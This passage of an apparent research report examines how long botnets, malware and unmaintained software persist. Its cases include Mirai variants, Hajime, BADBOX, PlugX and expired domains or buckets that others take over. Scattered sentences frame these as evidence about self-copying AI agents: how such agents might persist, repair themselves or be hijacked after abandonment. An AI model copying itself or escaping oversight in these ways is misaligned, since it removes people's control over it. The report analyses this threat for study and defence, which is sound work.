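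By early 2018 Griffioen could distinguish 39 strains. The largest, Miori, appeared on 75,249 hosts, and the strain that still used the name Mirai on 62,235. Their shares changed sharply from day to day, but only about 28,000 hosts, or 14 per cent, switched strains during the study. The other 175,000 or so carried only one strain, even if they caught it many times.

Frequent code changes did not guarantee a botnet's success. One of the 33 groups added new passwords quickly but ranked 19th by volume of address look-ups. The group with the most look-ups showed no such development in the collected samples. For these botnets, keeping the servers running may have mattered more than improving the program.

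### A botnet without central servers

Hajime infected many of the same kinds of device as Mirai but had no control server. Infected devices found one another through the public network that BitTorrent users share files on, and passed software and instructions directly between themselves. Hajime launched no attacks, and some researchers have speculated that its author meant well.

Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) searched the Hajime network every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018 for *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Each running copy had its own cryptographic key, so they could count copies without relying on addresses. They collected 10.5 million keys. A device received a new key after a reinfection or certain updates, so this total is closer to the number of times Hajime started than to the number of devices.

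For the first two months, only about 40,000 copies were active at once. Around 2,000 appeared and 2,000 disappeared every 20 minutes, enough to replace the whole population in less than seven hours. During a ten-day period in March, the median copy lasted 5.6 hours, although 18 per cent lasted longer than a day.

Hajime stayed at this level without new code. Its operator released no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018. Herwig and colleagues measured the population for seven weeks of that period and found it stable throughout. Every copy could look for new victims and supply files to other copies, so the botnet did not need one operator's loader. It still relied on the file-sharing network, including the well-known computers that newcomers use to join, but other people maintained those for their own reasons.

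New code made Hajime larger for a while. An update on 24 March let it exploit a flaw in routers made by MikroTik, and the number of active copies rose from about 42,700 late that evening to 71,000 in the first hour of 25 March. Hajime began to exploit another flaw on 8 May and peaked at 95,746 active copies 31 hours later. By 31 May the average was back to about 42,000. Both gains wore off within weeks, so an operator would have needed a steady supply of new flaws to keep the botnet at its peak size.

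On 26 March the operator also updated the version for the most common type of processor so that it could survive restarts. In a ten-day period in April, the median lifetime was 6.9 hours, only slightly longer than before. This figure probably understates the benefit. Hajime generates a new key when it starts, so a copy that came back after a restart would look like a new one.

### Why the family outlives its botnets

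Griffioen and Doerr (2020), in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, attribute much of the spread of device botnets to the release of Mirai's source code. Anyone who wanted a botnet could start from a working program, so the Mirai family no longer depended on its original author, whom a journalist identified in January 2017, or on the people behind any one variant. British police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker that February, but other botnets kept operating.

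*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, by Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, tracked infections from January 2016 to May 2020 and described Mirai's variants as still among the dominant families of device malware. New variants continue to appear. In August 2026, Poireault reported in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* on a Mirai-based botnet that uses infected devices to relay other people's internet traffic.

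The Mirai family has lasted ten years because people keep reusing its code and vulnerable devices are still available. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, attackers still widely exploit factory-set passwords. Each descendant is a new program with its own operator, servers and updates, and most copies of the 2016 original probably disappeared at the next restart, so the family's age doesn't show that a program can survive that long without maintenance. AI agents could form a long-lived family in the same way if somebody published the code for a self-copying agent. Others could then keep launching new versions even if every abandoned copy soon stopped.

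### Malware that comes with the device

Some cheap Android TV boxes are sold with malware already installed. If the malware is part of the factory-installed software, a restart loads it again. A factory reset may not remove it either, because the malware can be among the files that the reset restores. The malware also doesn't need to spread from device to device, since each infected box sold adds another host.

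BADBOX is the largest example. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports Google's estimate that its second version, BADBOX 2.0, had infected more than 10 million Android devices by April 2025. Its operators made money from fake advertising traffic and from relaying strangers' traffic through the owners' internet connections. Defenders cut more than 500,000 of the devices off from their control servers, or only about one in twenty if both figures are about right, and Google removed 24 related apps from its store.

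The operators rebuilt the botnet. On 18 November 2026 the security company HUMAN disclosed BADBOX 3.0, which sent advertisers about 40 billion fraudulent requests a day at its peak (Ernicke, 2026, *BadBox 3.0*). It used TV boxes, phones and tablets. Some of the streaming devices arrived infected (Udinmwen, 2026, *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests*). HUMAN says it has disrupted the new version. It expects the operators to adapt, as they did after the action in 2025, according to the news site ThreatRoundup (2026).

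In another recent case, investigators blame the manufacturer. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, reports that the company Videostrong planted a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android boxes and sold their use to criminals. The boxes were in more than 200 countries and territories. Security companies working with Japan's National Police Agency have disrupted the botnet, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026).

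Kimwolf, which also runs on Android TV boxes, has survived police action because its operators prepared a replacement. Authorities seized its servers in March 2026 and made an arrest in May. But the replacement, version 7, had been running since February, and its copies looked up their instructions on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs (Bada, 2026, *Boîtiers Android TV*). Kimwolf was still active in August.

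Active operators built the new versions of BADBOX and Kimwolf, but a box with factory-installed malware stays infected without an operator. If it loses its control server, the malware remains and may keep trying to contact the server until the owner replaces the box or someone replaces its software.

### How long home devices remain usable

The evidence is mixed on whether restarts explain the short infections on home devices. Herwig and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which home routers restarted about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones. If restarts ended most Hajime infections, copies in the United States should have lasted much longer than copies in Brazil or India, but they generally lasted less time. Crashes, lost connections and rival malware may end many infections before a restart does.

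An infection can be short even on a device that is a good host. Routers and cameras, like the computers on which Conficker lingered, usually stay on all day and get little attention. The creators of Carna, a botnet that ran on about 420,000 devices in 2012, said that about 85 per cent of those devices were available at any time.

Few of these devices get security updates promptly. Deutsche Telekom could fix its routers quickly because they had an automatic update system, but many manufacturers offered nothing similar. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of devices could remain in use after their makers stopped supporting them, as Windows XP computers had.

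It is harder to tell from botnet data how many years such devices stay in use. The studies of Mirai and Hajime lasted months and could rarely follow a device after its address or key changed. The continued use of factory-set passwords does not prove that the cameras of 2016 are still running, because manufacturers have since sold new devices with the same weakness.

Replacement matters most for malware that comes from the factory. Suppose a manufacturer sells 300,000 infected boxes a year and owners keep each one for four years, so that about 1.2 million are in use at any time. If the manufacturer stops selling them, that number will fall steadily to zero over four years, even if nobody removes the malware. A memory-only program on the same boxes could disappear within days unless it kept reinfecting them.

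## How quickly unchanged software stops working

An unchanged program can stay on its host for years and still stop working, because it relies on things outside its own code. It needs an operating system and usually libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. Many programs also need online services. If one of these changes or disappears, the program may fail.

How soon unchanged software stops working varies widely. In one large test, 28 per cent of software builds that had worked in 2023 failed less than two years later. In another, researchers rebuilt almost every package in a six-year-old collection that specified exactly what each package needed. Most malware is more like those packages, because it has few dependencies and often runs on machines that hardly change.

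### How code fails without changing

Unchanged software often stops working because the libraries and operating systems it depends on change. Docker packs a program and the libraries and system files it needs into an image, following a recipe called a Dockerfile. *Dockerfile Flakiness* (Shabani, Alian and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dockerfile that requested the latest version of the Alpine operating system and then installed Python libraries with pip. It worked until Alpine adopted a rule that stops pip from altering the system's own copy of Python. Specifying a fixed version does not always prevent such failures. Another Dockerfile specified an old version of the Go programming language, and the build failed because other code it downloaded needed a newer one.

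Programs that rely on online services can fail in more ways. A company may shut down the interface that programs use to send it requests, or change the format of its replies. Certificates expire on a fixed date, and access keys and accounts lapse when nobody renews them. A program that uses no outside service can still fill its disk with its own log files. An operating system update can also remove a feature, as when Apple's macOS stopped running 32-bit programs in 2019.

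A program that has failed this way may keep running. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) reran notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results. Some ran for days and did nothing but log failed web requests.

The software engineer Meir Lehman formulated his first laws of software evolution in the 1970s. The first law holds that a program in real-world use becomes less and less useful unless people keep adapting it. This can happen even if the program runs perfectly. A tax calculator from 2010 may still run, but it will give the wrong answer for this year. The second law holds that these adaptations make the program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it, so upkeep tends to get harder.

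Konrad Hinsen, a computational scientist, proposed the term "software collapse" for what most people call software rot in *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), because the foundation beneath the code changes while the code itself does not decay. AcaWiki's *Dealing With Software Collapse*, a summary of Hinsen's later article, lists building on a solid foundation with few dependencies as one remedy. Hinsen was writing for scientists, who rarely share ready-to-run programs. They share source code and often list the libraries it needs without exact versions, as Hinsen explains in a reply to readers in *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*. Malware usually arrives ready to run, so failure rates for scientific code probably overstate how fast malware rots.

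### Reruns of published research code

Most of the measurements come from researchers who downloaded published scientific code and tried to run it. By far the largest of these tests was *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), in which Pimentel, Murta and colleagues ran notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. They installed the libraries each notebook's project listed, or a standard scientific set if it listed none, and allowed five minutes for each run. Samuel and Mietchen used a similar method for biomedical notebooks but ran only those whose listed libraries they could install.

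*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested files written in R, a statistical programming language, from Harvard's Dataverse archive, and counted a file as a success if it ran in any of three versions of R. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that worked out from an R project's code which libraries it needed. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) drew its notebooks from GitHub projects that at least four users had marked as favourites.

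| Study | Code | Number tested | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | Python notebooks, 2013–2018 | 863,878 | 24% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | Python notebooks from biomedical papers | 10,388 | 12% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | R files, 2010–2020 | 3,830 | 25% |
| Saju and colleagues | R scripts, mainly from social science and psychology | 460 | 26% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Popular notebooks | 42,546 | 19% |

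The figure for the Harvard archive excludes files that timed out, about half of the total. Even code that runs may give a different answer. Only 4 per cent of the notebooks in the 2019 study reproduced their original results, as did 879 of the 1,203 biomedical notebooks that ran.

Missing libraries were the most common problem. They stopped 29 per cent of the notebook runs in the 2019 study, while missing or misplaced files stopped 13 per cent. Saju and colleagues found that 98.8 per cent of the R projects they examined had no file listing the libraries they needed. Thirty-two of the original 296 projects no longer had the files the researchers were looking for.

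Software engineers' own research code may do a little better. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) covers code published with papers at ICSE, a software-engineering conference. Ten of the 20 packages from 2023 ran fully and four ran partly.

For the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, ReScience, a journal for replications, invited researchers to rerun the code behind articles they had published before 2010, without writing a new version. The software site BSSw reports 38 participants. Most succeeded, although "it was not without pain", according to a participant's post in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020). In Stanford CIS's *Challenge to scientists*, the reproducibility researcher Victoria Stodden calls ten years "roughly equivalent in the software world to infinity". But the participants had volunteered and knew their own code, so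 their success is weak evidence about programs that nobody maintains.

### Code that aged and code that never ran elsewhere

Much of the code may never have run on any computer except its author's, so a low success rate does not show that it has aged. A notebook's author can run its parts in any order and delete a part after running it, so the notebook can work for the author but fail for someone who runs it from the start. In the 2019 study, 36 per cent of the notebooks with a clear running order had parts that were run out of sequence. Other programs looked for files in a folder that existed only on the author's machine.

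Trisovic and colleagues corrected some of these mistakes automatically by removing references to the author's folders, standardising the text format and installing missing libraries. This raised the share of files that ran from 25 to 40 per cent. Most of the mistakes would have stopped the code from running on somebody else's computer even on the day of publication. Nguyen and colleagues classed only about a fifth of failures as "pathological", meaning that the code had errors that a suitable set-up could not fix. Most of the other failures came from missing data files or libraries that the author may well have had.

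If ageing caused most failures, older code should fail more often. Samuel and Mietchen found that notebooks from newer projects did not generally do better than those from older ones. The Harvard study found no significant correlation between the version of R and the year of publication, although a 2015 version of R worked best with code from 2016 and 2017. The Harvard study was a weak test of ageing, because even the older versions of R tried to install the latest libraries.

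To measure how quickly software stops working, researchers need code that they know once worked. Shabani and colleagues tried to build images for 18,055 GitHub projects in 2023, and 55 per cent failed at the first attempt. Over nine months, they then rebuilt the 8,132 successful projects 32 times without changing the build instructions. Of these, 798 (9.8 per cent) failed at least once because of something outside the project. Some failures were temporary, such as when a server did not respond, so fewer than 9.8 per cent stopped working permanently. Problems with downloading, installing or using dependencies accounted for 61 per cent of the errors.

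The best measurement of ageing comes from *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026). It uses records of 5,298 builds that succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 of them (72 per cent) still worked. If builds fail at a constant rate, their half-life is about four years.

Many of the successful builds had also changed. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images that Malka and colleagues could compare with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same version of every package. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) could build images for only 56 per cent of 2,000 projects. That sample did not start with working builds, so the failures include recipes that had never worked as well as those that stopped working with age.

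These studies measure whether people can rebuild a program, but a copy that is already running does not need rebuilding. The four-year half-life is therefore most relevant to programs that download and assemble their software on each new machine, as an AI agent that copies itself might have to do.

Limited repairs can get some broken programs working again. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), 13 of 39 old research programs could be tested as they were, and 24 after limited restoration. Without a maintainer, a program would need to make such repairs itself, perhaps with the help of a language model.

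### Vanishing pages and shorter certificates

The web changes fast enough to break programs that depend on particular addresses. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* sampled almost a million pages archived between 2013 and 2023, and checked them in October 2023. A quarter had gone, including 38 per cent of those from 2013. Most of the missing pages were on sites that still worked, but for 9 per cent of the sample the whole site had stopped working.

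Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that its Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15 per cent of the dead pages. These copies may help a person, but not a program that looks only at the old address. Pew counted a page as lost only if it returned an error showing that the page or its server no longer existed, but a program can fail sooner, for example when a page's layout changes.

A web certificate, which confirms that a server belongs to the address it claims, has a fixed life. Once it expires, browsers warn users or refuse to connect. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the body in which browser makers and certificate issuers agree the rules, voted to shorten the maximum life of certificates from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

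The change comes in steps, which DigiCert, a certificate issuer, sets out in a timetable:

| Date of issue | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The Forum gives several reasons for shortening certificate lives: the information in a certificate becomes less reliable with time, and shorter lives make it easier to replace a type of encryption that turns out to be weak and encourage owners to automate renewal. The Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, so an abandoned server could keep a valid one for up to five years. From 2029, it will keep one for less than seven weeks unless renewal is automatic.

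Automatic renewal still requires upkeep. An issuer must check that the applicant controls the web address, and the ballot cuts how long it can reuse an earlier check from 398 days to 10. The renewal software must therefore keep working, and somebody must keep paying for the address. Programs that do not use public web certificates avoid this deadline.

### Ten services with a 5 per cent yearly risk

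A simple calculation shows why the number of dependencies matters so much. Suppose that a program needs ten outside services, and that each has a 5 per cent chance every year of changing or closing in a way that breaks the program. The chance that all ten still work after a year is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. After five years it is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. For n services with a yearly risk p, the chance of surviving t years is

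(1 − p)^(nt)

| Services needed | Working after one year | Working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 86% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |

If a program needs ten services, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, half the copies would stop working in about 16 months. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but it is close to the rate at which web pages disappear, which is 38 per cent in ten years, or 4.7 per cent a year.

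The calculation assumes that the services fail independently, which is doubtful because several may run on the same company's computers or use the same payment card. If all ten always failed together, the program's chance of surviving five years would be 77 per cent instead of 8 per cent, the same as if it depended on a single service.

Copies of a program may also share services. If each copy has its own accounts, about 60 per cent of them will still work after a year. If they all rely on the same ten services, there is a 60 per cent chance that every copy works and a 40 per cent chance that none does. The average number of working copies is the same, but in the second case every copy can stop working on the same day.

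The risk of a web page disappearing probably isn't the same every year. About a fifth of the pages Pew sampled from 2021 were gone two years later, whereas a steady loss of 4.7 per cent a year would have removed only 9 per cent. Pages that survive their first years are apparently more likely to last.

In other cases, age makes little difference. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) repeated 109 tests that AI coding agents had run to learn about their surroundings, such as which commands a tool accepts. The earlier finding still held in 78 cases. The share was 67 per cent for findings less than 30 days old, 78 per cent for those between 30 and 90 days old, and 68 per cent for older ones. The failures came from particular events, such as an upgrade to a tool. The records covered only eight months, but they suggest that a program's survival may depend more on whether such an event occurs than on its age.

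Finally, the calculation assumes that the program needs every service. Conficker's operators needed only one of its 250 daily addresses, so losing most of them made little difference.

### Programs that keep working for years

A program that carries its own libraries and uses no online services avoids most of these risks. It can still fail if the operating system or hardware changes, though some systems can run very old programs. A reader in the Slashdot discussion of the ten-year challenge reported that 22-year-old Java code still ran on current versions of Java.

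Freezing the environment can protect a program that needs many libraries. The package manager Nix records exactly which dependencies each package needs, including indirect ones. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) rebuilt 99.94 per cent of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old Nix collection. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) repeated the test on 17 versions of the collection, and between 99.68 and 99.95 per cent of the packages still built. At the Docker builds' failure rate, only about 38 per cent would have worked after six years.

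Somebody still has to store the frozen files. A finished Docker image also fixes its contents, but Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that GitHub projects had uploaded in 2023 and found that 2,079 were gone. Such routine deletions would not affect a copy already on the machine where it ran, but a new machine could not download the image.

Running a program on an old computer that never updates protects it in much the same way as a frozen environment. One participant in the ten-year challenge used a vintage Apple IIe to try a program written 32 years earlier. This protection lasts only as long as the hardware, and *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) warns that programs tied to unusual hardware have a natural time limit. It also does not protect a program from changes on the internet, so a computer unchanged since 2008 may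 be unable to connect to a website that has since been updated.

Programs on public blockchains can also run for years without a maintainer. A blockchain such as Ethereum stores a program on thousands of computers, whose owners earn fees for running the network. Users pay a fee each time they run the program, so its author need not rent a server. The program usually stays the same unless its author built in a way to change it. However, it runs only when somebody calls it, and it relies on outside services for information such as share prices. Changes to the network can also break it. In 2019 Ethereum raised the charge for reading stored data, and some older programs with fixed spending limits could no longer complete certain operations.

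Worms depend on much less than most scientific programs. They usually arrive ready to run, and they need little more than a compatible operating system, a network connection and other machines with the same weakness to keep spreading. In the calculation, they are like programs that need no outside services. Conficker's half-life of about 77 weeks reflects what owners did with their machines, and its code would probably have worked for much longer on the same computers.

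Computers that never update also keep the system features that a worm uses. When owners change their systems, old malware can fail quickly, as the Jerusalem virus did when people switched to Windows 3.

The parts of malware that earn money usually depend on more outside systems than the parts that spread it do. A program that steals bank details must recognise the bank's current website, and one that sends spam must get past current filters. These functions can fail years before the program stops copying itself.

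## Lost control servers, expired domains and abandoned infrastructure

Malware that takes orders from an operator needs an address to connect to, and the operator usually rents that address. A domain name must be renewed regularly. An IP address usually comes with a rented server and goes back to the hosting company when the rental ends. If the domain expires or the server rental ends, another customer can get the address, but the infected machines keep trying to connect to it.

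An operator who loses the address loses control of those machines, but they stay infected. If the malware accepts orders from any server at the address, the next person to register the domain can command every machine that connects and could start maintaining the program, for the price of the domain name.

### The PlugX worm and its $7 address

PlugX is a program for spying on computers and controlling them remotely. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* traces it to 2008 and to front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda added the ability to spread on USB flash drives, so that PlugX could reach computers with no internet connection. Once on a computer, this version copied itself to other flash drives without being commanded to.

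The PlugX worm attracted attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022. In early 2023, *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) described outbreaks there and in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. All the samples it covered contacted a single IP address. In September 2023 the server at that address was not responding, and two researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. They expected a few thousand infected machines, but their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second (Aimé and Meslay 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*).

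Nobody outside the group knows why Mustang Panda gave up the address. The researchers knew of three other control servers for the worm's variants but could not tell what had happened to them, so the group may have abandoned only part of its network. But SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that the operators no longer controlled the machines that used this address, although the botnet was still active.

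Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted Sekoia's server each day. Over six months, the total reached 2,495,297 unique addresses, according to SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs*. Reassigned addresses could explain most of the gap. If the same 95,000 machines had connected throughout and each had changed address once a week, the six-month total would have been about 2.6 million.

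Aimé and Meslay therefore described PlugX as "essentially a small botnet". Senki's *PlugX Infections* quotes a statement from the Paris prosecutor's office that there were several million victims worldwide. That number probably comes from the six-month count of addresses.

The daily count also suggests that the worm was still replacing at least some of its losses. At Conficker's median rate of decline, a botnet would shrink by about a fifth in six months. If PlugX stayed between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses for the whole period, it shrank by a tenth at most.

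On one day the requests came from 152 countries, but about 15 countries had more than 80 per cent of the infections. Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States were among the worst affected. Sekoia noticed that many of the worst-affected countries belonged to China's Belt and Road investment programme and had coastlines where China had invested heavily, which might indicate the worm's purpose. Sekoia put little weight on this, because China invests almost everywhere and the worm had been spreading for about four years. These countries had little else in common, so the worm may have started in several places.

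### Removing PlugX from other people's computers

Sekoia found that it could order infected machines to delete PlugX. Doing so would have altered strangers' computers in more than 170 countries, with uncertain legal consequences, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Each could choose networks in its own country, and for three months Sekoia's server would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal order.

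The researchers offered two methods. A simple deletion order cleaned the computer but left any flash drive infected. A small clean-up program could also disinfect a flash drive, but only if the drive was plugged in at the time, and the program would have moved and deleted files on the drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mainly used the deletion order.

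French authorities began their operation on 18 July 2024 and expected it to last several months, according to Vumetric's *French Authorities Launch Operation to Remove PlugX Malware from Infected Systems* (2024). They shared the method with other countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency. Thirty-four countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware and ten went ahead. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, about 11 per address. Some addresses probably had many infected machines behind them, and flash drives may have reinfected machines at others.

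In the United States, the FBI first tested the deletion command to check that it did no other damage. It then obtained nine court warrants, the first in August 2024, and had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* notes that owners typically did not know their computers were infected. The FBI informed them afterwards through their internet providers.

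The French-led and American totals, which may overlap, add up to fewer than 10,000 addresses, computers and networks, whereas 90,000 or more addresses had contacted the server every day. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but the removals probably reached only a small part of the botnet. They could not reach offline computers or flash drives that were not plugged in. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the use of flash drives made the worm "nearly unstoppable".

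### Backdoors that report to expired domains

The security company watchTowr looked more widely for lost addresses like PlugX's. In 2024 it paid $20 for the former domain of a server that held ownership records for web addresses ending in .mobi. More than 135,000 systems, including government, military and university mail servers, were still contacting the old server, according to The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025).

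In early 2025 watchTowr published *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, a study of web shells, the hidden control pages that intruders leave on hacked websites. The developers of some popular web shells had secretly added a second backdoor that notified them whenever another intruder used their program. Many of these developers later let the domains that received the notifications expire. watchTowr registered more than 40 of the domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without sending any commands in return.

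Researchers identified over 4,000 live backdoors, and more than 3,900 hacked domains had the same type of backdoor. Four of the hacked systems belonged to governments, including one at Nigeria's Federal High Court and others in China and Bangladesh. They also found hacked universities in Thailand, China and South Korea.

The PlugX infections ran unattended, but the most common type of backdoor here sent its request only when someone opened its control page, and the request came from that person's browser. The visitor may have been an intruder or, as watchTowr suggests, a website administrator. The count therefore leaves out backdoors of this type that nobody opened. The backdoors stopped reporting to their original creators when the domains expired, but they remained usable.

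### Storage that programs still request

watchTowr next studied ordinary software instead of malware. Many companies distribute programs and updates from storage spaces they rent from Amazon, called buckets. If a company deleted a bucket, someone else could create a new one with the same name, and any program that still used the old address would connect to the new one. The researchers found and registered about 150 abandoned buckets that governments, software companies and open-source projects had once used.

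Over two months the buckets received more than eight million requests, or roughly 130,000 a day. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur* lists software updates, ready-to-run programs, complete virtual machines and settings for security equipment among the requested files. The requests came from NASA and other US government networks, from other governments including the United Kingdom, Poland, Australia and South Korea, and from military networks. They also came from banks, universities, large corporations, a major payment card network and several security companies.

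The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of machines, because one machine can request the same file thousands of times. More than a million requests were for files that developers' computers download automatically when they build a program. Many of these requests came from projects that still used a crash-reporting tool after its owner had replaced it.

Some of the software had been obsolete for years. Almost 3,000 IP addresses requested files for Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021, and some of the requests came from installed copies looking for updates. Another bucket had once supplied a popular programming tool. The tool's developers removed the bucket from their instructions in March 2015, but it was still receiving requests more than nine years later. Only Amazon knows exactly when each bucket's owner gave it up.

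Not all of these requests would have let a new owner take control. Linux computers looking for updates to an antivirus program, for example, check that each package has the right digital signature, so they would have rejected a substitute. Other programs made no such check, and neither did PlugX, which is why Sekoia could give it orders. How much control a new owner gains from an abandoned address depends on whether the program's author built in a way to recognise genuine instructions.

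Developers who give up a bucket also lose their usual way of repairing the software that depends on it. Schneier, in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that they can no longer use the bucket to send those copies an automatic fix. They may also be unable to find out which copies depend on it. An unmaintained program of this kind can keep checking for updates after its maker can no longer provide them.

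### How long defenders keep seized domains

A seized domain, like WannaCry's kill switch, works only while somebody maintains it. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2019) is the largest study of how long defenders keep seized domains running. The study covers about a million domains from blacklists and known sinkholes. It uses six years of records showing which servers the domains pointed to, along with historical registration records, to work out when defenders seized each domain and when they let it go.

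The study identified 625,692 seized domains and 19 sinkhole operators, including the FBI, Microsoft, security companies and registrars (companies that sell domain names). Defenders had taken 64 per cent of the sinkholed domains before criminals could use them. Most of these were addresses that malware generates by formula, as Conficker did.

Defenders held a domain for about two years on average, with registrars averaging one year and Microsoft three. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly owners clean their machines. The last column of the table applies Conficker's median decline of 0.009 a week to each period.

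| Holder | Average time held | Infected machines remaining at Conficker's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars | 1 year | 63% |
| All holders | 2 years | 39% |
| Microsoft | 3 years | 25% |

Many domains had become available much sooner. The researchers checked a registrar's listings between October 2017 and May 2018 and found that about 350,000 (56 per cent) of the domains seized over six years were back on the market, as were 7,148 (14 per cent) of those seized in the previous ten months. The proportion varied by domain ending. Fewer than 20 per cent of the seized .org domains were available, probably because the organisation that runs .org keeps such domains blocked until a court decides otherwise.

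A released domain is dangerous only if infected machines or former customers still visit it. Just over half of the released domains were generated by formula. Where malware uses a new set of addresses each day, as Conficker did, few machines will contact an old one again. A domain written permanently into a program is a greater risk, because every surviving copy continues to contact it.

The researchers confirmed only two cases in which the original operators had reused a seized domain. One was an illegal online pharmacy that returned to business after two seizures. The other was the website of a hacking group, bought back by people who said they were its original members. They could easily have missed other cases, because they considered only domains that different organisations had seized at separate times and required an archived copy of the website from the period in between.

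Some defenders neglected their own infrastructure. The Conficker Working Group let the domains of three sinkhole servers expire in 2011, and 29,677 seized domains still pointed to them in July 2018. Researchers took control of a domain that the FBI had seized in 2012, because it still relied on a cloud account that was no longer active. They reported the problem, and the organisation that runs .org blocked the domain in October 2018.

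### Old infections under new control

Andromeda, malware that criminals used widely in the early 2010s, shows what can happen when nobody keeps control of the old domains. Police arrested its alleged mastermind in 2017. Four years later, the malware turned up on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children, Computer Weekly reports. One version, first uploaded to a public malware archive in 2013, also kept spreading on USB drives.

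In 2022 somebody registered at least three of Andromeda's expired domains and used them to install spying programs on selected machines in Ukraine that already had Andromeda. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the activity to August and September 2022. The security company Mandiant suspects Turla, a hacking group linked to Russia, according to Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*. Mandiant was still finding Andromeda in many industries at the time but saw the spying programs only in Ukraine, as SecurityBrief Asia notes.

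The original operators built Andromeda to make money, while the new ones apparently wanted intelligence. The infections became useful again about nine years after that version first appeared, without anyone having to maintain them in the meantime. A new operator could take over abandoned AI agents in the same way if the agents still accepted instructions from an address that the operator could register.

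There is now a regular trade in such leftovers. In 2026 the security company Infoblox described groups that buy expired domains because hacked websites still send visitors to them. The groups that hacked the sites had left code there that contacted the domains, and the buyers began receiving visitors immediately, without having to hack anything. *Inherited Trust as an Attack Tool* gives the size of three of these groups' holdings, using Infoblox's names for them:

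| Group | Active since | Domains controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffy Squirrel | 2020 or earlier | more than 500 |
| Shady Squirrel | July 2023 | more than 700 |
| Swiping Squirrel | 2022 | more than 3,000 |

These groups make money by reselling visitor traffic. Their domains are a tiny part of the used-domain market. Infoblox counted about 65,000 expired domains a day passing to new owners in the first half of 2026. Among general-purpose endings such as .com, nearly one in five new registrations was for a previously owned domain. In *Used domain names are valuable*, SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, said the findings were unsurprising but was concerned by the scale of the criminal activity.

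### Why nobody shuts it down

Abandoned infrastructure lasts because usually no one is responsible for shutting it down. An operator who has moved on gains nothing by deleting old malware, and the owners of infected machines often don't know the malware is there. A registrar or hosting company can resell an address without checking what still connects to it. A researcher who acquires the address may have no legal right to alter the machines that connect to it.

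The same gap exists for legitimate products. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) examined 61,500 abandoned Android apps for controlling household devices. Every app used at least one domain that was unreachable, had changed owner or appeared on a blocklist. Of the sensitive data flows that the researchers traced, 38.4 per cent led to or from a broken service. After a manufacturer abandons an app, the copies on people's phones can keep sending data to these domains, and nobody is left to change the addresses the app uses.

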